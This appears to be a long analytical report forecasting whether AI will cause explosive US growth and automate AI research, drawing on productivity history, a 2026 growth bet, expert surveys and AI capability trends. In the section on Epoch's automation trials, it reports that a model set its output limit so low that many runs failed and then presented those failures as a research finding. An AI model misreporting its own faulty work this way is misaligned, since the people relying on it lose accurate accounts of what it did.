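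Some later studies did find the effect Lucas predicted. Rudebusch reports that Jesper Lindé found significant shifts in a similar experiment, but thought Lindé's model described the economy poorly. Surico and Lubik (2006), in *The Empirical Relevance of the Lucas Critique*, found that the usual tests are biased toward finding stability when the size of the random shocks differs between regimes, as it did in the United States. Once they allowed for this, the critique mattered in the actual data as well as in simulations. The failure to find Lucas's effect is therefore partly due to the tests' bias.

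The record supports keeping statistical relations through an ordinary change of policy, since the shifts were usually too small to matter and the more theoretical models did worse. It is much weaker evidence about an event far outside past experience. Estrella and Fuhrer warned that stability across past changes does not guarantee stability across changes that have not yet happened. A central bank that responds more strongly to inflation still deals with the same kind of firms and workers. That would not be true if AI systems could do most jobs, and neither Volcker's disinflation nor the tests on it are evidence about a change that large.

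### Noticing a change in productivity growth

Productivity, the output from an hour of work, is the measure in this record closest to the growth that advanced AI might change. In the United States it grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, by about 1.5% in the 1970s, and by nearly 3% again from the late 1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects forecasts made at the time.

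Economists were slow to recognize two breaks in US productivity growth. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put the long-run rate at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, and economists took about five years to appreciate how large the slowdown was. Growth picked up again in the mid-1990s, but in 1997 the economist Alan Blinder still put the trend at 1.1%, in line with the average of the previous 23 years.

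The table shows long-run forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), beside the latest year's growth as the government first published it and as it stood in 2004. All figures are percentages.

| Early in | Previous year's growth, first published | Same year, as of 2004 | CBO | CEA | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
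| 1997 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Forecasters in early 1997 had figures showing a slowdown in productivity. The government later more than tripled its estimate of productivity growth for 1996, partly by changing how it measured output. Overestimates helped produce the 2001 peak, since growth in 2000 was first estimated at 4.4% and later revised to 2.8%. Forecasters watching for a break in growth rely on figures that will be revised for years.

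Edge and colleagues found that one simple rule described the forecasts very well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If the trend falls from 3% to 1.5% and growth is then 1.5% every year, the rule's estimate is 2.3% after five years and 1.9% after ten. It takes almost six years to close half the gap. Raising the weight from 0.115 to 0.22 halves that time. But productivity growth swings by about as much from year to year as the trend moved in either break. With swings of 1.5 points and no change in the trend, the estimate would typically be off by 0.4 points with the lower weight and 0.5 with the higher.

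The forecasters' slowness was therefore reasonable for a shift of that size. A much larger shift would be easier to notice. If growth jumped from 2% to 10%, a single year's figure would be more than five standard deviations from the old trend, and there would be no reason to wait for the rule to adjust. Forecasters could still miss the early stage of explosive growth, when growth might rise by only a point and look like a good year.

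Interest rates may not give an earlier warning. In Edge and colleagues' model, if everyone recognised a lasting rise in productivity growth at once, long-term interest rates would jump, and employment and investment would fall sharply. If people learn gradually, rates rise slowly while employment and investment boom, as happened in the late 1990s. Low long-term rates therefore show that lenders do not expect much faster growth, but lenders may recognise it no sooner than everyone else.

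The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* puts average productivity growth from 1995 to 2007 at 2.5% a year. The forecasts of early 2001, made amid talk of a "new economy", were close to that, and Blinder's 1.1% was far too low. The report also cites two projections that put future growth nearer 2%, faster than before 1995 but slower than during the surge. A forecaster who accepted the break still had reason to expect part of the increase to fade.

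A longer reference class would have done better than Blinder's in 1997. Edge and colleagues use 2.2% in their model, based on averages since the Second World War, which is only 0.3 points below what followed. Their average includes a few later years, which makes the method look slightly better than it should. The same figure would have been about a point too high for most of 1974 to 1996. An average over several regimes forecasts poorly while any one regime lasts, but it is much less wrong when the regime ends.

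## Combining the forecasts, with a worked example on explosive growth

A long average like the 2.2% for US productivity blends several regimes even in years when everyone knows which one they are in. A forecaster can instead make one forecast on the assumption that the present regime lasts and another on the assumption that it ends, and weight each by its probability. For a yes-or-no event, this mixture forecast is

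P(event) = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₀

where w is the chance of a break before the deadline, p₁ is the chance of the event if the break comes, and p₀ is its chance if the break does not come.

Suppose an American utility planner in 1972 wants to know the chance that electricity demand will grow by less than half over the next ten years. On the old trend, demand would double, so p₀ might be 2%. If growth slowed sharply, p₁ might be 70%. A planner who thought the trend had a 20% chance of breaking would forecast 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 15.6%. Demand actually rose by about 29%.

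Nearly all of the 15.6% comes from the first term, as it will whenever the old regime almost rules the event out. The forecast therefore depends mainly on w and p₁, and both depend on what counts as a break. If any lasting change in growth counts, w is large and p₁ is tiny. If only growth of 15% counts, p₁ is 100% and w is the probability the forecaster set out to estimate. For explosive growth, a useful definition of the break is the arrival of AI systems that can do most human work, physical as well as cognitive, as cheaply and reliably as people, because observers could recognise that without looking at growth figures.

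### Setting and updating the weight

By a rough count, each of the main American series in the energy, population and macroeconomic records has broken once every 20 to 40 years. At that rate, the chance that a given series breaks within seven years is between 16% and 30%. But even the largest of these breaks, in electricity demand, cut the growth rate by less than two thirds. Taking growth in US output per person from 2% to 15% would multiply it more than sevenfold, so ordinary breaks are the wrong reference class for setting the weight. Changes of growth mode are large enough, and counting them by doublings gave a chance of 3.5% to 5% a decade, or about 3% in seven years.

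Evidence about AI can then move the weight. The rule works on odds, the chance of a break divided by the chance of none:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a break is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI models are completing longer and longer software tasks. If AI is going to be able to do most work by the early 2030s, progress of this kind by 2026 was almost certain, say 95%. If not, it had perhaps a 20% chance of happening anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 4.75, which raises a weight of 3% to 13%. Carollo and colleagues also find little effect on national productivity so far. If that had a 70% chance with a break on the way and a 90% chance without one, the weight falls back to 10%.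 These percentages are guesses, but they show what to ask about each piece of news, which is how likely it would be with a break on the way and how likely without one.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Ten benchmark records set by the same few models are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a forecaster should not multiply ten likelihood ratios. A forecaster who takes a starting weight from a survey of experts should update it only on what has happened since the survey, because the experts had already seen the earlier evidence.

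### What a small weight costs

Forecasting contests often use a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero. Suppose w is 10%, p₁ is 30% and p₀ is 0.1%. The mixture then gives 3.1%, while a forecaster who ignores the break gives 0.1%.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the break (0.1%) | −0.001 | −6.9 |
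| 10% weight on the break (3.1%) | −0.031 | −3.5 |
| 50% weight on the break (15%) | −0.163 | −1.9 |

Moving from no weight to 10% loses 0.03 if nothing happens and gains 3.4 if the event occurs, so it helps on average as long as the event's true chance is above about 0.9%. Most of the protection comes from the first few per cent of weight. Moving from 10% to 50% loses more than four times as much as the first move and gains less than half as much.

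The mixture also limits how far a forecaster's log score can fall below that of either component forecast. Its probability for any outcome is at least w times the break forecast's probability. A forecaster who puts 10% weight on the break can therefore score at most ln 10, or 2.3, below someone who was sure of the break, and at most 0.11 below someone who was sure there would be none. A forecaster with both w and p₀ at zero would score minus infinity if the event happened.

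None of this applies to betting money. A bet's payout is proportional to the stake, so a bet on an unlikely event is worth buying only if the price is low enough.

### The terms of the 2026 growth bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that five people agreed in August 2026 on whether AI would cause very fast growth in the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000. If p is its probability of winning, it breaks even when p × 240,000 = (1 − p) × 60,000, which gives p = 20%.

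The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official real output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the earlier peak excludes rebounds like the one in the spring of 2021, when US output was about 12% higher than a year before, mostly because the pandemic had cut it in 2020.

The bet's threshold is 15% growth, half the 30% that defines explosive growth, and it applies to one country for one year. A single jump would be enough, even if growth then fell back to 2%. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) separate inventions such as the light bulb, which raise growth only until the market is saturated, from inventions with longer-lived effects. Either kind could meet the threshold. Growth of 14% a year for five years would not, though it would almost double output per person.

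Once the bet settles, later data revisions, even large ones, cannot reopen it. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third official estimate of that quarter. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides. There is no escrow, so each winner has to trust the loser to pay.

The 20% is the break-even chance at the bet's odds, and the bettors' beliefs could be some way from it. The parties adjust the payments for inflation, but a dollar may still matter less to people who live in an economy growing by 15% a year. If it is worth half as much to them in that case, the break-even chance rises from 20% to 33%. MacAskill's side would then need to believe the chance was above 33% to expect a gain, while Moll's side could believe it was anything up to 33% and still want the bet. The lack of escrow also raises the break-even chance, because the fast-growth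 side is owed four times as much if it wins and so has more to lose if the other side doesn't pay.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on expert opinion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy first without assuming a particular rate of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and gave a probability for each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks at no greater cost, which is close to this report's definition of a break. The researchers reminded respondents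 that regulation and slow adoption could delay the effects.

The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. In that scenario, the median forecast was 3.3% a year for 2025–29 and 3.5% for 2045–49, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for the later period. AI specialists expected 5.3% for the late 2040s, with a range of 2.3% to 9.3%.

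The researchers invited 4,866 experts to take the survey, and about 3% finished it. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which changed little. But no weighting can correct for views that make people more willing to spend a day on it.

The 1% to 7% range comes from the medians of the economists' lower and upper estimates, which limits the effect of outliers. When the researchers averaged the economists' full distributions instead, the top of the range rose to 8.4%. This pooled forecast is a mixture over economists, and it is the better guide for someone who doesn't know which economist is right. But the researchers capped growth at 10% and asked about five-year averages, so the survey gives a value for w and only a loose ceiling on p₁.

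Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement was more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy (p₁ in the formula) than about how capable AI will become (w). The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ about capabilities. If Karger and colleagues are right, new benchmark results will not bring the two sides together.

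Earlier attempts to bring them together by argument also failed. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. After reading each other's arguments, with prizes for understanding them, the median superforecaster moved from 5% to 2.5% and the median AI expert stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's case and still did not converge. The essay, written by the sceptic in the debate with Besiroglu, attributes this to weak evidence. It argues that people should stay near their starting beliefs when evidence is weak, and that those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI.

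### Does the lack of precedent survive the break?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the reasons economists gave for expecting modest growth. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. That record fails the test for surviving data, because it comes from economies with a limited supply of human workers, and the break removes that limit. So the record is strong evidence for a low p₀ but very little evidence about p₁. Economists who use it to lower both are assuming that the break will not matter.

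Rich countries have had single years of very fast growth. The US economy grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, as it put idle workers and factories into war production. Ireland's official output rose by about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. America has no comparable pool of idle workers today, and it is too large for a few companies' accounts to raise its output that much. These cases justify a p₀ slightly above zero.

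The economists' other reasons hold up better. They pointed to decades of delay before earlier inventions raised productivity. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920. Much of such a delay comes from redesigning workplaces, which AI could speed up, and some from waiting for old equipment to wear out, which AI could not speed up as easily. Economists also cited the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Those construction times remain a useful guide at least until robots do the building, and that period covers most of the time before the 2033 deadline. An ageing workforce, another of their reasons, would matter much less if machines could do the work, while war and political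 upheaval would matter at least as much as before.

### Models with AI workers

Besides the escape from diminishing returns, Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons to expect faster growth if AI can replace workers. The number of AI workers could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would give a large one-time boost to output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that if AI workers are cheap, people will spend a disproportionate share of extra income on more of them, and the effective workforce could grow by more than 10% a year. The amount of computing an AI worker would need is very uncertain. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if such AI arrives.

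Their critics mostly accept the algebra. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%, and that a textbook model with reasonable-looking numbers will produce explosive growth. They also think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Moll is a party to the bet, so he has money on this.

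They advise people to think about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of only 4.7% a year, while expecting them to be ten times as rich implies 16.6%. This is good advice for long forecasts but less relevant to the bet, where one year of 15% growth would raise Americans' income as much as seven years of 2% growth.

Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, enough customers and investors to match the extra output, no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value, and explosive technical progress from AI automating research. If each had an independent 80% chance, all five would hold 33% of the time, and at 50% each they would hold 3% of the time. But multiplying separate guesses will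 give too low an answer, because the conditions are not independent. In a world that automates quickly, AI is also more likely to speed up research, and firms have more reason to invest.

The fifth condition may not be necessary either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% in 2030, although faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity. The model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, so it probably understates the effect of research.

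MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that the modest and the extreme forecasts use nearly the same formula. The productivity gain is roughly the share of work that AI can affect, times the portion of that work firms hand to AI, times the saving on the work handed over, times labour's share of costs. Daron Acemoglu forecasts over ten years, as do Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, while Korinek and colleagues forecast over six.

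| Forecast | Work AI can affect | Portion handed to AI | Saving | Labour's share | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 53.5% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 57% | 6.8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.2% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 14.4% |

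Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost, so their 0.80 is a cut of about 55%. The highest gain is twenty times the lowest because each of the first three inputs is two to three times larger, and these differences multiply.

A 14% gain in productivity becomes a 32% gain in GDP by 2030 because firms also add capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that by that point AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment is nearly 12%. If growth without AI would have been 2% a year, almost half of the 32% arrives in the last year. Even this scenario would narrowly miss the bet's threshold in 2030, because GDP growth of 15% is 14.4% per person when the population grows by 0.5% a year. The fast-growth side would need the acceleration to continue past 2030, where Korinek and colleagues stop, largely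 because they leave out robots.

How much a given amount of automation adds to growth depends on how well cheap AI work can substitute for the work that remains. Computing power is the usual cautionary example. Jones points out in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2%. He attributes this to "weak links". If a product needs many steps, speeding up some of them helps only until the slow ones limit output.

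The model of Korinek and colleagues makes this precise. Their elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is 0.5. In the simplest case, where people start out doing all the work and AI then does a share s of it for free, output per person rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)²

That is a doubling if AI does 30% of the work, a sixfold rise at 60% and a hundredfold rise at 90%. If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, the factor is only 1/(1 − s), or 1.4, 2.5 and 10. The weak-links argument against explosive growth is therefore strong while AI does a third of the work, but poor if it does nearly everything. The formula also gives the rate of adoption the bet would require. To raise output by 15% in a year, before any extra investment, AI would have to take over about 7% of all work that year at no cost, or 13% if tasks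 cannot substitute for each other. The share would be larger at realistic costs.

Other models give results on both sides of this. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, but passing 30% a year takes automation of close to 50% to 70%. Simulations by RAND for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. Jones and Tonetti, using a model fitted to 70 years of American data, find that automation speeds up growth so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would otherwise have been.

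In Clancy and Besiroglu, Clancy objects that economists are using such models outside the setting they built them for. Samuel Hammond's *The limits to explosive growth* (Foundation for American Innovation) likewise calls the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu useful thought experiments with a limited method. Both are right, but the objection also applies to Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration, since their data come from an economy where people did most tasks. The objection is a reason to keep p₁ well away from both 0% and 100%.

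### Two sets of inputs

The table applies the mixture formula to the bet, using illustrative inputs. The inputs in the left column are close to the surveyed economists' views, and those in the right column reflect generous assumptions about AI.

| Input | Near the economists | Generous to AI |
|---|---|---|
| w: AI that can do most work arrives in time | 14% | 33% |
| p₁: the bet is won if it does | 3% | 35% |
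| p₀: the bet is won if it does not | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the fast-growth side wins | 0.5% | 12% |

The 14% is the economists' average for the rapid scenario. The 33% is that average updated on evidence three times as likely if such AI is coming as if it isn't, which is one reading of the progress since the survey closed. For p₁, the economists' upper estimate of growth in the rapid scenario was 5.5% a year for 2025–29, so a year at 15% by 2033 would be far outside what most of them expect. The 35% in the other column is lower than Erdil and Besiroglu's 50%. Their threshold of 30% growth for the whole world is harder to reach, but they allowed until 2100, whereas here new AI would have to arrive, spread and show up in national statistics within seven years.

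With the generous inputs, the fast-growth side should still expect to lose about $25,000 of its $60,000. It would break even if p₁ were 60% with the same w, or if w were 57% with the same p₁. People who expect AI to do most work by 2030 can hold such views, but the bet makes sense for them only if both numbers are high, and much of the public argument is about w alone. A forecaster who finds the two columns equally plausible should average them and forecast 6%.

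The 2022 tournament offers a rough check. If the chance of a year of 15% world growth were the same every year until 2100, the AI experts' forecast of 25% by 2100 would imply about a 2.5% chance over seven years, and the superforecasters' final forecast of 2.5% would imply about 0.2%. Both groups answered before most of the recent progress in AI, and a single country can reach 15% growth more easily than the world can, so somewhat higher figures are reasonable now.

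### Checking against current data

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, find the clearest effects of AI in investment and prices. Spending on data centres has climbed sharply, and demand for parts such as memory chips has raised prices enough to push up headline inflation. More and more firms use AI, but most use it little or not at all. Effects on jobs look small and mixed. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition is still ahead.

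If AI took over 7% of all work in a year, the economy would look very different from this. But Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted data fit both a future of modest effects and the early stage of an extreme one. Almost all the divergence in their scenarios comes after 2027, so growth figures for 2026 and 2027 have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move a forecast.

Official statistics could also miss part of the change, or register it suddenly. According to a summary of work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, and its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year. National accounts do not track this growth. The sector is about 0.8% of the economy, so if statisticians adopted the adjustment in full, a chained index like the one used for GDP would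 rise by an extra 0.008 × ln 27, or nearly 3 percentage points a year. If the sector reached 5% of the economy at the same pace, the adjustment would add about 16 points and could decide the bet by itself. GDP leaves out much of this output because firms buy it to make other things, and Korinek and McKelvey propose separate accounts that would not change the headline figure. However, the bet's terms do not cover a change in how the government measures output.

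Growth figures should become informative from about 2028. Growth still below 4% in 2029 might have a 30% chance if the fast-growth side is going to win by 2033 and a 95% chance if it is not. Seeing it would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.32, which would cut a forecast of 12% to 4%. Adoption data could move the forecast sooner, because firms have to hand over the work before output can rise.

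## Applying the method to automated AI research

AI research may be one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI takes over, because the researchers work mostly on computers and their employers build the AI tools. A forecaster has to estimate when AI systems will do nearly all the work of improving AI, and whether AI would then improve faster. The record of AI progress is good evidence on the first question, because people have produced almost all of that progress and will continue to do so until the event. It is weaker evidence on the second, because AI systems would by then have replaced people in nearly all of that work.

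Both questions need a deadline and someone to judge the outcome. The first could be whether, by the end of 2029, an outside evaluator with access to a leading laboratory will have concluded that it could keep 90% of its pace for three months without its human researchers. The second could be whether, by the end of 2030, some laboratory will have made as much progress in twelve months as it would have made in three years at its 2024–25 pace.

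Without an agreed judge, people can disagree about whether a threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and she concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already met it.

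### How forecasts of AI have done

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament that asked about 15% growth, also asked about AI test scores up to mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute checked these forecasts in its 2025 report on the tournament's near-term accuracy. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
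|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Questions about long passages (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. A fair estimate is that the results favour the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the four questions as independent, and much the same few models drove all four results.

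In June 2026 the Institute published an update on timelines, based on a poll taken in April and May about when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. AI research is only one of those occupations, so AI could automate it much sooner. People who underestimated AI's test scores in 2022 may also be underestimating its progress here, although this is a different kind of target.

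There are few other results to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and reports that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. One recent forecast about the speed of AI research appears to have been too low. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times.

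### Time horizons

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours.

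METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would move a forecast date by only about four months. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because at the start of 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

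A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Models could therefore move through the early range quickly without improving much. Recent growth is better evidence of progress because it comes from the range where longer tasks are harder.

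### One trend or a break

The other series is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should share this measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. At the new rate, the progress of the previous three years would take five months.

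Despite the apparent break, capability did not follow loss in either period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's models improved greatly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Loss does not measure that stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out.

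In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell much faster, but two indices that combine many tests stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use the extra text they produce while working on a problem.

The fall in loss could have more ordinary explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the loss is falling fast because OpenAI is catching up, and the fall should slow. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. The slope that Cotra, Denain and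 Cunningham found after the break is also based on models from less than a year.

In a comment on METR's Anthropic findings, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found a similar pattern in capability scores. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's doubling on top of the earlier one, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but they are not. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year later.

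AI capability appears to have followed one trend, which roughly doubled its pace around 2024, while the sources of progress changed. Life expectancy forecasters faced the same situation when gains shifted from children to older people. A forecaster can extend such a trend for a year or two, but should not count the break in loss as separate evidence of faster progress. The trend also describes only some tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

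### The same models at real work

Epoch AI tested AI on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best two models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work the AI produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

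New models arrived within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. They reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. These results are strong evidence that no released model could run a research group in November 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2029, because one new model scored 17 points higher than the October leaders, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because AI could already do it.

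METR's tests of judgment are consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it need not invalidate the trend. The table extends the 27-hour figure from November 2026, counts 2,000 hours as a year's work, and assumes that the 33-fold gap also applies to tasks that AI completes half the time.

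| Length of task | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month's work, on tests | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A year's work, on tests | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| A year's work, on real tasks | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

Naam also found the gap widening, which would push the last row later. A forecast of automated research has to correct for two errors. Forecasts of test scores made in 2022 were too cautious, and people who treat test scores as a measure of real work have been too optimistic.

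### When AI does the research

If AI did nearly all the work of improving AI, would progress speed up? Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) treat this as a question of whether the returns to research effort outrun diminishing returns. They model several fields whose discoveries help one another, such as software and chips, but a single field shows the idea. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given set of chips can do, and E the research effort. Then

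growth rate of A = k × E × A^(−β)

where k is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. This is the model behind Davidson's earlier count of AI research, written with β in place of 1 − φ.

When people do the research, E grows as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%, so the next doubling takes 71% as long and progress accelerates. If β is 1.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

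The main base rate for β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which estimates how much research each unit of progress required. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year.

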